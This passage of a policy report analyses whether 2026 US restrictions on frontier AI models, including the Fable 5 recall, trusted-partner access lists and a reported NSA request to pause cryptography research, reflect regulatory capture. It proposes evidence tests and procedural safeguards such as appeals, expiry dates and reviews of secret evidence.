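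Defenders of single-company orders argue that some dangers cannot wait for a general rule. If a model on sale to hundreds of millions of people can be turned into a hacking tool, attackers could use it throughout a public consultation lasting several months. An order aimed at one company can take effect the same evening without restricting harmless products. Sacks defended the Fable order on these grounds, describing it as a last resort after Anthropic had, in his view, put its product before safety. Christakis accepts in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, but thinks it may also have been disproportionate.

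McGuire agreed that drastic controls would be right for an actively hostile company, but he doubted that officials should start with them when a company is willing to cooperate. He also said he didn't know whether the flaw had to be repaired within half a day or could have waited for a longer discussion, and the case for a fast order depends on that. Even if urgency justified the 90-minute deadline on June 12, it could not justify leaving Anthropic on June 30 with no written test for when the government might act again. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials are left with emergency controls and private pressure because they lack proportionate remedies and a standard process for evaluating models.

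Anthropic started one such process after the shutdown by drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. Such a scale could help officials decide within hours whether a jailbreak calls for a recall or a routine repair, but the companies drafting it make some of the products it would be used to judge, and officials are not required to use it.

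## How to tell capture from legitimate security regulation

Nearly all the restrictions described so far had a stated security reason and could also benefit some company or official. Critics usually point to the benefit, while officials point to the security reason. Neither is enough to judge a restriction, because a captured rule can still address a real danger, and companies or officials can profit from a legitimate one.

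### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to establish three things. First, the accuser must say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that evidence could contradict it. Second, they must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Third, they must show that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Someone who can show only some of this should be careful about what they claim.

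Suppose a critic suspects that a large security company captured the process for choosing trusted partners. Congress has passed no law on the subject, so the critic could use Trump's June order to define the public interest. The order says that early access should strengthen critical infrastructure, and by that standard new models should go first to the organisations whose repairs protect the most people. The critic would then need the names of the companies that officials accepted and rejected, to see whether they had passed over hospital suppliers for firms that protect few people. The critic would also need evidence that the company influenced the process, such as a meeting after which officials changed their criteria. Officials have published neither the names nor the criteria, so for now the critic could do little more than define the public interest.

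People who allege capture often offer a motive instead of evidence of what the industry did, which is the hardest part to document. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which neighbours heard a father and son argue a few days before the father's death. Detectives would be right to question the son, but a jury should not convict him on the argument alone.

The oldest example scholars use to show that the railways captured their regulator is a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which put the railways under a federal commission. He predicted that the commission would adopt the railways' view as it got older. The letter proves only that Olney, who had a stake in the outcome, expected the railways to capture the commission. A leaked memo in which an AI company hoped to profit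 from a licence would have the same weakness as evidence.

Some famous cases of capture look different when historians check the records. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Wallach recounts the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to widen the broadcast band. Engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of a wider band. Later writers nevertheless treated the decision as radio stations shutting out competitors.

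Even proven corruption may not explain a policy. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, took bribes and excessive gifts from companies they regulated. But the agency's preference for more drilling had broad public support, so it might have made the same decisions without the bribes.

Wallach thinks Carpenter and Moss's standard is exceptionally hard to meet, because people disagree about what the public interest is. He also criticises a contributor to their volume for inferring capture from the fact that businesses were heavily involved in rule-making and consistently succeeded, because her data could not distinguish a business that had captured an agency from one that had won the argument.

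He also worries about how people use the word "capture." Someone who calls an agency captured can avoid explaining what is wrong with its policy by dismissing the policy's defenders as tools of the industry. David Sacks's charge against Anthropic carries this risk. Even if Anthropic wants safety tests for selfish reasons, a critic still has to explain why the tests would be bad for the public.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are currently more common. They also acknowledge that citizens and policymakers almost always have to judge on inconclusive evidence. A legislator who must vote next month on renewing a rule can't wait for conclusive evidence, so she needs to know how far each piece of available evidence should change her mind.

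### Why a list of winners proves little

Stigler recommended inferring a policy's purpose from its effects by looking carefully at who gains and who loses. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

Economists have nevertheless based large claims on such searches. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules placed a greater burden on small firms and on industries in the South, and concluded that larger rivals were using regulation against them. In 1992 W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He presumed that they liked the limits because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could have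 survived for other reasons, such as inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law.

*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in their volume, adds that the public's interest and the industry's may coincide. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows how this could happen in AI. In its mathematical model, one company develops an AI model and another adapts it for a particular field. Some well-designed rules made the product safer and left both companies better off. An investigator who looked only at who benefited might suspect capture.

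Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such a finding is worth:

P(captured | evidence) = P(evidence | captured) × P(captured) ÷ P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given". To apply the formula using invented figures, imagine 1,000 security rules, of which 300 are captured and 700 are sound, so a rule picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of being captured. Suppose that incumbents gain from 95 per cent of the captured rules and 70 per cent of the sound ones, and that 50 per cent of the captured rules but only 10 per cent of the sound ones contain an exception that the rule's purpose can't explain.

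| What the investigator finds | Captured rules (of 300) | Sound rules (of 700) | Chance that the rule is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents gain | 285 | 490 | 285 ÷ 775 = 37% |
| Incumbents do not gain | 15 | 210 | 15 ÷ 225 = 7% |
| An unexplained exception | 150 | 70 | 150 ÷ 220 = 68% |
| No unexplained exception | 150 | 630 | 150 ÷ 780 = 19% |

Learning that incumbents gain from a rule raises the chance of capture only from 30 to 37 per cent, because incumbents also gain from most sound rules. Finding an unexplained exception in the rule raises it from 30 to 68 per cent, because captured rules are five times as likely as sound ones to contain one. Knowing who gains is more useful for clearing a rule than for condemning it, since the chance of capture falls to 7 per cent if incumbents gain nothing.

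The answer also depends on how common the investigator thought capture was beforehand, so two people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether a rule is captured. Someone who thinks that only 10 per cent of such rules are captured should raise their estimate for a particular rule to 36 per cent on finding an unexplained exception, while someone who starts at 60 per cent should raise it to 88 per cent.

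An unexplained exception is weaker evidence of capture when officials wrote the rules in a hurry. If haste left such exceptions in 30 per cent of sound rules, finding one would raise the chance of capture only to 42 per cent. A determined critic can also find something odd in almost any rule. If a sound rule has ten features, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of looking suspicious, at least one will look suspicious 65 per cent of the time. Critics should therefore decide what would count as suspicious before they read the rule.

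### Practical tests

The most useful evidence is the kind that honest officials can easily provide and self-serving ones can't. Officials should first be able to describe the harm they expect and show that the restricted model adds to what attackers can already do, which is the marginal-risk test used for open-weight models. This evidence is stronger if it comes from someone who neither sells the model nor competes with it.

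The restriction should also cover the people and products that cause the danger, and no others. A poor fit can be a sign of a hidden purpose, as Stigler thought it was with oil quotas, but it can also be a mistake. In Laufer and colleagues' model, some minimum safety requirements made products less safe because the original developer relied on the legal duty of the company that adapted its AI model. Suppose the developer spends $6 million on safety and the adapter spends $2 million. If a law makes the adapter spend $4 million and the developer responds by cutting its spending to $3 million, the total falls from $8 million to $7 million. The developer saves money and the public is less safe, even though nobody lobbied for that result.

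If a milder measure would reduce the danger almost as much, officials should explain why they didn't choose it. RUSI warns that attention to frontier models may distract from basic defences such as secure logins and resistance to phishing, which protect against attackers whichever model they use. But a milder measure also has to work in time, and training a large workforce to recognise phishing can't replace repairing a flaw that criminals are about to exploit.

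Equal treatment is easier for outsiders to check. Two companies whose models have the same dangerous abilities should face the same limits, even if one of them has criticised the president. Outsiders can swap the companies' names and ask whether the decision would still make sense. If it wouldn't, officials need to point to a relevant difference, such as weaker security at one company.

Officials should give reasons for their actions that are specific enough to be disproved. A tester could check the claim that "this model can break into a hospital network without help", but "national security" is too vague to test. Written reasons can also expose a bad motive. In its memorandum on Anthropic, the Pentagon counted the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk it posed, and the court in California relied on that.

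Finally, someone other than the official who imposed the restriction should be able to review it, and it should lapse unless officials renew it. Expiry matters most in an emergency, when officials may have to act on a single alarming report. Such a report can justify a two-week delay but not an indefinite one. A fixed end date obliges officials to bring better evidence if they want to renew the restriction. It also reduces what they could gain by selling relief from it, since a company can more easily wait out a short restriction.

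### How strong the evidence of danger is

The cyber risk that officials cite is real. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models broke into this one without human help in every run they completed, and a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network was hardened and the testers had not deliberately planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research.

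Progress had been fast. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had limited to about 20 approved customers in June, never got through the harder network. That result fits OpenAI's judgement at the time that Sol did not cross its risk threshold, although officials in June could not have known how Sol would do on this test.

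The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. RUSI notes more generally that developers regard many evaluations as harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that results vary with the software around the model. The December results are therefore better evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy than of what an ordinary customer could do through OpenAI's service.

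These results are a good reason to test models before release and to give defenders a head start. They also weaken the case for permanently exempting open-weight models, since users can remove those models' safeguards. But officials can't use them to decide which companies deserve early access, or to explain why one developer should lose a product while a competitor keeps selling a similar one. Results from December also can't justify an order from June, which has to be justified by what officials knew at the time.

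The report also weakens one argument for secrecy. The British institute published what the models did, how often they succeeded and how much it cost, but not instructions for the attack. American officials could describe their own reviews the same way.

### The reported request to pause cryptography research

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises newspaper coverage of a restriction that would apply to research, long before a company has anything to release. On December 3, 2026, The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The agency had reportedly made the request some weeks earlier.

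The officials feared that AI might soon find ways to break the encryption that protects bank payments and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials worried that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

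On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Outsiders therefore have to weigh several reporters' unnamed sources against the agency's account. Both could be partly right if the agency asked for limits on one kind of research and doesn't regard that as slowing AI.

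If the request happened, it doesn't look like capture by the industry, because neither company had an obvious way to profit from stopping its own research. OpenAI seems to have been frightened too. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But his instruction may have followed the agency's request, so it isn't clearly independent evidence of the danger.

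The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer that nobody else find the weaknesses it uses. The Times also reported that the agency had spent months testing cryptographic standards with AI and had kept the results to itself. But on December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies publicly urged organisations to move to the newer standards immediately. This is stronger evidence against a selfish motive than any assurance from the agency could be, because an agency that wanted to keep exploiting old encryption would have little reason to hurry everyone into replacing it.

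A complete pause could have made the new standards less safe. On November 30, Anthropic had published four papers on a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematical foundations of two of those standards, though it stressed that the work was theoretical. If the new standards have a weakness, it is much better to find it before banks worldwide finish switching to them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The small team described in the reports would have let some research continue, but the agency would have had a say over who learned the results.

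### Four restrictions compared

The table applies the tests to the reported request and to three earlier measures: the classified threshold above which a model counts as covered, the list of trusted partners, and the June 12 directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

| Test | Classified threshold | Trusted-partner list | June 12 directive | NSA's reported request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
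| Evidence of the risk | Strong | Strong enough to justify a short list | Disputed, since weaker models could do the same tasks | Reported by the companies themselves, but details are secret |
| Fit | Good for closed models, with a reported gap for open ones | Unknown without the criteria | Poor, since it covered foreigners but not American criminals | Partial, since foreign developers could carry on |
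| Less restrictive options | Few, since the review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days | Admit more small operators of critical systems | Ask for a quick repair first | Guard the findings and replace old encryption |
| Equal treatment | Possible, if officials apply one threshold to all | Outsiders cannot check | Doubtful, since comparable models stayed on sale | Unclear, above all for Google |
| Stated reasons | General purpose published | None published for individual choices | Legal grounds, but few details of the threat | None published; the agency disputes the reports |
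| Review and expiry | Time limit on each review, but no right to sue under the order | Advantage ends at general release, but no appeal | Lifted after 18 days, but can return without a hearing | No known end date |

The classified threshold looks most like legitimate security regulation, because it is based on what a model can do and officials have a good reason to keep the exact tests secret. The main doubt is whether officials apply it consistently, since the framework's terms are reportedly vague.

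The trusted-partner list is the hardest to judge. The danger justifies keeping the list short, and the list is a milder restriction than making everyone wait for the general release. But three of the tests depend on information that officials have withheld. A legitimate list and a captured one would look much the same from outside, so a fair observer should not have changed their view much.

The directive does worst, because it missed the most likely attackers and left similar models on sale. In the example of 1,000 rules, those would count as unexplained exceptions. But that example included only captured and sound rules, and officials can also make honest blunders when they panic. Suppose that 300 of the rules are captured, 400 are sound and 300 are honest blunders, and that unexplained exceptions appear in 50 per cent of the captured rules, 10 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent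 of the blunders. That gives 150 captured rules, 40 sound ones and 120 blunders with exceptions, so the chance that a rule with an exception is captured falls from 68 per cent to 48 per cent.

These tests are better for detecting bad regulation than for explaining it. To establish that a bad rule is also a captured one, an investigator has to show that an interested party caused it, as Carpenter and Moss require. No report suggests that a competitor asked for the June directive. A legislator can conclude that the directive was badly designed without deciding whether it resulted from capture, and that may be enough to write a better law.

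The NSA's reported request has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The danger is extremely serious, and there is some evidence of good faith. But because the request is informal, the companies have no text to check and no end date. OpenAI and Anthropic could in theory refuse, but what happened to Fable gave them reason to comply.

### Metcalf's argument against trusting safety rules

Some writers think that AI safety rules are so easy to capture that governments should be wary of the whole category. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, makes this case at length. He defines capture as the use of regulation by organisations with economic or political power to "unjustly enrich themselves". This is broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition, since it can cover self-serving officials as well as companies, but it requires a judgement about what is unjust. The argument runs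 roughly as follows:

1. Rules on new technologies are prone to capture.
2. AI safety rules are especially prone to it, because the subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold most of the power.
3. Captured safety rules would do serious harm, by entrenching those companies and putting unjust barriers in front of smaller developers.
4. Existing proposals for preventing capture are inadequate.
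5. Governments should therefore be cautious about regulating AI safety.

Dickinson supports the claim about new technologies by citing a long history of fearful lawmaking, from the printing press to deep fakes. Carpenter and Moss's contributors offer some evidence against it, having found that capture was far from complete in each agency they examined, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation. But capture could easily be worse in AI than in the average case, because those agencies have published procedures and years of experience with outside scrutiny, whereas the White House reviews AI models under a framework it won't release.

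Complexity does give companies an advantage, because officials depend on them for information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has modelled how companies can profit from knowing more than their regulator. Wallach objects that McCarty's model assumes companies fully understand the social costs of what they do. AI developers don't, since their systems' abilities often surprise them. An official with a good testing team may learn something about a system that its developer doesn't know, so capture through expertise is less certain than Metcalf assumes.

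High stakes can help self-interested companies hide their motives. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's theory, whose sincere fears help companies that want protection. What RUSI calls securitisation is a similar process among governments. Officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers, with little ordinary debate. But high stakes also make it more dangerous to have no rule. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, companies have more reason to exploit a safety rule, but the rule is also more valuable.

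Concentrated power should make it easier for the leading companies to organise, though they often want different things. Smaller companies have also asked for rules. During the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out that "even challengers" wanted the government to intervene. Challengers can have selfish reasons too, but they are unlikely to ask for a barrier against themselves.

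The harm a captured rule would do should be compared with the harm of having no rule. Suppose a safety rule would do the public 100 units of good if it were sound and 20 units of harm if it were captured. With a 30 per cent chance of capture, its average net benefit is 70 − 6 = 64, and the public should reject it only if the chance of capture exceeds 83 per cent. If a captured rule would do 300 units of harm instead, perhaps because it created a lasting monopoly, the average is 70 − 90 = −20, and the public should reject the rule once the chance exceeds 25 per cent. People who agree that capture is likely can therefore disagree about regulation if they differ on how bad capture would be and how easily a later government could undo it.

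In this second case, safeguards could change the answer: if they halved the chance of capture to 15 per cent, the rule would be worth 85 − 45 = 40. Metcalf's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his claim that existing remedies are inadequate. If some of them work reasonably well, his other premises support designing rules carefully more than doing nothing.

Supporters of regulation have often already considered the risk of capture. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, complained in a comment on the LessWrong post *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent human extinction know well that governments are flawed and that regulation can end in capture. To persuade them, an opponent has to show that capture would probably do more harm than the danger, or that the rule wouldn't reduce the danger.

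### What secrecy does to the evidence

A sound security rule may fail the practical tests because officials can't reveal their reasons for it. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of capture. Suppose 30 per cent of security rules are captured, and officials keep their evidence secret for 90 per cent of captured rules and 60 per cent of sound ones. Learning that the evidence for a rule is secret then raises the chance that it is captured from 30 to only 39 per cent.

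Secrecy is stronger evidence of capture when it has no obvious security purpose, as when officials hide the criteria for choosing trusted partners. If officials hid such criteria in 80 per cent of captured cases and 20 per cent of sound ones, finding them hidden would raise the chance of capture from 30 to 63 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but the gap between the two rates is the reason to ask exactly what officials are hiding.

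Secrecy does more harm by hiding other evidence. In the original example, an investigator who could read the rule would end up at 68 or 19 per cent, depending on whether it contained an unexplained exception. An investigator who can't read it stays at 30 per cent. People then judge a secret rule mainly by how much they already trust the officials, so the same trusted-partner list can look prudent to one person and like favouritism to another.

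More of the government's review may be secret than the published order suggests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks officials handled the encryption problem well. He doesn't name the models or give the reasons. Those decisions may all have been right, but outsiders can't test decisions they don't know about, so only someone with a security clearance and no stake in the result could check them for capture.

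### Capture that leaves no rule to examine

Another objection is that these tests apply only to restrictions, so someone who relies on them will notice capture that creates rules but miss corrosive capture, which weakens or blocks rules. Carpenter and Moss demand the same standard of proof for both kinds of capture. An official who exempts a model from review should be able to show that the model is less dangerous, that the exemption fits that difference, and that similar models get the same treatment.

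The tobacco industry shows why an investigator has to consider who benefits from regulation as well as who benefits from its absence. One contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume treats the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over capture by the industry. Wallach replies that people had honest reasons to oppose the attempt, since the law the agency used would apparently have required it to ban cigarettes altogether. He adds that Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, lobbied for regulation by the agency in the 2000s and could easily have been hoping to keep new competitors out.

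Weak regulation can also be what voters chose. A study of mine safety in the same volume found that the responsible agency responds to political change and tends to favour the industry more under Republican administrations. The study describes this as "electorally sanctioned pro-business government", which may be bad policy without being capture. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency that drifts away from the law it is supposed to apply. An AI rule that Congress openly votes down is therefore less suspicious than one that officials drop after a private call.

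Companies can also weaken regulation without asking officials for anything, which leaves no official decision to test for capture. The legal scholar Tim Wu studied how developers designed file-sharing networks to make copyright law hard to enforce. Yew and Judge borrow his idea to argue that companies can use technologies meant to improve safety, privacy or fairness in a similar way, either to avoid the cost of existing rules or to influence future ones.

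Inaction usually leaves less evidence than action, because a restriction has a date, a text and somebody who objects to it, while a proposal that officials quietly abandon may have none of these. Sacks's call to Trump in May is unusually well documented, probably because the White House had already invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch the president sign the order.

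## Safeguards on officials who control access

When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, Anthropic had no hearing, no published standard to meet and no end date for the order. Americans who lose disability benefits get more protection than Anthropic did. Congress could give AI companies similar protections, but each would prevent only some abuses, and several would take time that officials may not have in an emergency.

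### Rules written in advance

In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from cutting off steel the army needed for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power. A statute limits officials best if it specifies who may act, what danger justifies acting and which measures they may take. This stops officials from claiming new powers in a crisis, but not from stretching an old law, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to a model's answers. Congress can prevent that by making the new power the only one officials may use to control access to AI models.

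Published criteria make it harder for officials to reward friends. The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China, for example, set conditions that any chip maker could read. Criteria don't help if they are as vague as the June order's aim of promoting "secure innovation". Officials can also write criteria to fit one company. A rule that admitted only security companies with more than 20,000 business customers would look neutral even if everyone involved knew that just one company qualified.

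A right to equal treatment protects a company that officials have singled out. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2000, an Illinois village refused to connect Grace Olech's house to the water supply unless she gave up the use of a 33-foot strip of land. The village had asked other owners for 15 feet, and Olech said it was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Court let her sue. A developer could make the same argument if officials recalled its model while leaving an equally capable one on sale. But officials usually win such cases if they can name any reasonable difference between the two companies, and two AI models always differ in some way.

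### Reasons, deadlines and expiry dates

Written reasons make it harder for officials to hide a motive. In 2018 the commerce secretary decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the answers would help enforce voting-rights law. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question before anyone gave him that reason, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected his explanation as contrived. If he had given no reason, or only a vague one, the judges would have had nothing to compare with the records.

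Deadlines stop officials from using delay as a punishment or a bargaining tool. The US Food and Drug Administration has had target dates for reviewing new drugs since 1992. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others. The agency disputed the finding, but deadlines could plausibly lead any understaffed office to rush its decisions.

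A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under that blueprint, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An overworked evaluator would then let dangerous models through. If developers had to wait for the evaluation instead, an official could block a model by doing nothing. Legislators could avoid both problems by letting a senior official extend the deadline once, for a short time and with written reasons.

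An expiry date limits how long officials can rely on an old warning to restrict access. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. But presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, because renewal takes little more than a signature. An expiry date works better if officials need new evidence to renew the restriction.

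### Appeals, inspectors and reports to Congress

An appeal lets someone other than the original official review a decision. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, not the agency that chose the winner. The office has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to suspend the contract in the meantime. A similar right would let a security company challenge its exclusion from the trusted partners. But the approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol had the model for only 13 days before everyone else, so a ruling after 100 days would help the company only with later models. Appeals also tend to miss favours, because a company that officials wrongly admitted won't complain, and its competitors can't unless they know who is on the list.

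Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, can find favours that nobody appeals. They can demand internal documents, including secret ones, and report to Congress. However, they can only recommend changes, and the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The White House has no inspector general, so none oversees the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office to which developers sent their lists of proposed trusted partners for access to AI.

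Reports to Congress let legislators notice patterns that no single company can see, such as three orders in a row against critics of the president. But legislators can do little with a report unless enough of them agree to act. For example, presidents must notify Congress of large arms sales, and in 2019 both chambers voted to block several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the sales went ahead.

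### Reviewing secret evidence

Officials sometimes have evidence that they can't show the company, such as an intercepted message in which foreign spies discuss how to use its model. A federal judge can read such evidence in private. But a judge who hears only from the officials has to find the weaknesses in their case without the company's help.

One remedy is to let a lawyer with a security clearance argue against the government. The American court that approves secret surveillance can appoint such lawyers, and since 2015 it has generally had to consider doing so when a case raises a new legal question. Britain has used "special advocates" since 1997, mainly in immigration and terrorism cases. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but then generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. This restriction would be a serious handicap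 in a dispute about AI. If secret logs seemed to show a model helping an attacker, the developer's engineers might know that the logs came from a routine test, but the advocate couldn't ask them without permission.

Alternatively, the government can give the company an unclassified summary. A 1980 law lets American criminal courts substitute summaries for classified documents. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted his movements, must know enough of the case against him to answer it. A bare statement that a model "poses a cyber risk" would not meet that standard, but a summary describing the task, the method and the result would, and it could still leave out who told the government.

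AI developers can make better use of a summary of secret evidence than most accused people can, because they can often repeat the experiment it describes. In the Fable case, Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw, so the two sides could have argued about that part of the evidence without revealing secrets.

Courts defer most to officials' predictions of danger, and less to their views on procedure or the meaning of a law. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but the court would not review the president's judgement of the threat. Judges sometimes look at the facts too. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the Pentagon's designation of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company.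 The Pentagon had relied largely on an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. The outcome can also depend on which law the officials invoke, as the conflicting rulings on Anthropic's supply-chain designations show.

Congress can also limit what courts may review. The Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick cited in his letter on Fable, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, under which Xiaomi won its case. Anthropic would have had to argue that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or exceeded his legal powers altogether, which is usually harder to prove than a lack of evidence.

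### What the EU's AI Act lets officials do

The EU publishes the rules on what information officials may demand from AI developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, request the documents a developer must keep and other information needed to check its compliance with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

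Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained was not enough to judge whether the developer had complied, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, but it must again give reasons and a deadline.

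Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the developer offers commitments during talks about a risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and close the matter. Anthropic's commitments in June were much less certain because Lutnick could decide, without any stated test, that the company had broken them. In the EU, a developer can challenge a binding decision in court, and judges can cancel or reduce a fine.

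The EU's Act offers a model for how officials should demand information, but not for how they should choose the first users, because it has no equivalent of the trusted-partner list. It also does not cover national security, so it would not restrain a member state's intelligence agency. The Commission writes guidance on the rules, investigates developers and fines them, and a cautious legislator might separate those powers. It could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, so there is little experience to judge by.

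### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The White House could improve Executive Order 14409 without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, proposed two changes to the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its technical mistakes.

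The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable.

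This would be a good check against influence from AI companies and a weaker one against officials. The centres depend on the government for contracts, and the NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor might hesitate to say that its main customer's test was wrong. Sending each assessment to Congress as well would make it harder for officials to suppress an inconvenient result.

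The federation proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, so a rule might admit any company that maintains software used in hospitals or power stations, whether or not it is already an OpenAI customer. Published criteria would solve more of the problem than the outside assessors would, because rejected applicants and journalists could compare a decision with a standard, though they would still need to see the decisions. The coalition that asked Trump to publish the framework in September wanted some of the same information.

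### What the federal bills would allow

Trump's order, which a later president could revoke, doesn't let officials block a release. Several bills would give the government that power by statute. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays its terms as reported by Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides.

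| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would allow the government to stop a model | An imminent risk of a catastrophe | No emergency power in the sponsors' summary; a court could order a developer to obey the Act | A judgement that the model is unsafe |
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A judge, at the request of the federal or a state attorney general | Not reported |
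| What they must prove | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding of fact | That the developer broke a duty, such as publishing a safety framework | Not reported |
| Who can challenge it | The developer, first inside the department and later in court | The developer, when it defends itself in court | The company, in federal court |

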